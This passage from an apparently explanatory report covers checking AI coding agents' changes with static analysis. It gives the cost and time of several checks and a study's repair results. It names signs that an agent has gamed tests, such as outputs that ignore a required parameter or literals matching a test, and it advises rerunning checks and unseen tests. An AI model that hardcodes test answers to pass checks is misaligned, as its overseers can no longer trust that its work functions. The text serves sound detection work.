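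| Full proof of correctness | suspected functions, if at all | median of 143 minutes per GPU kernel | Vedadi Gargary and colleagues |
| New project-specific checker | written once per rule | up to 50 minutes | He and colleagues |

Even a cheap check needs a time limit, since the dependence graph with summaries took over half an hour on perlbmk.

In Wynter's study, working with findings nearly tripled Sonnet's average cost per change, to $0.17, and nearly doubled Fable's, to $1.73. But Sonnet with findings repaired twice as many runs as Fable alone, at about a fifth of the cost.

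The strongest reason to block a change automatically is a proof that a result ignores a parameter the task requires it to use. A lint warning or a literal that matches a test is a reason to look more closely. After a repair, the team should rerun the checks on the final version, along with tests the agent hasn't seen. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, found that letting models revise code in response to an analyser lowered their scores on one set of hidden tests by up to 9.94 percentage points, even though the revised code had to pass the public tests. The loss didn't recur on newer contest problems, so it may be specific to that benchmark, which the models had probably seen in training.
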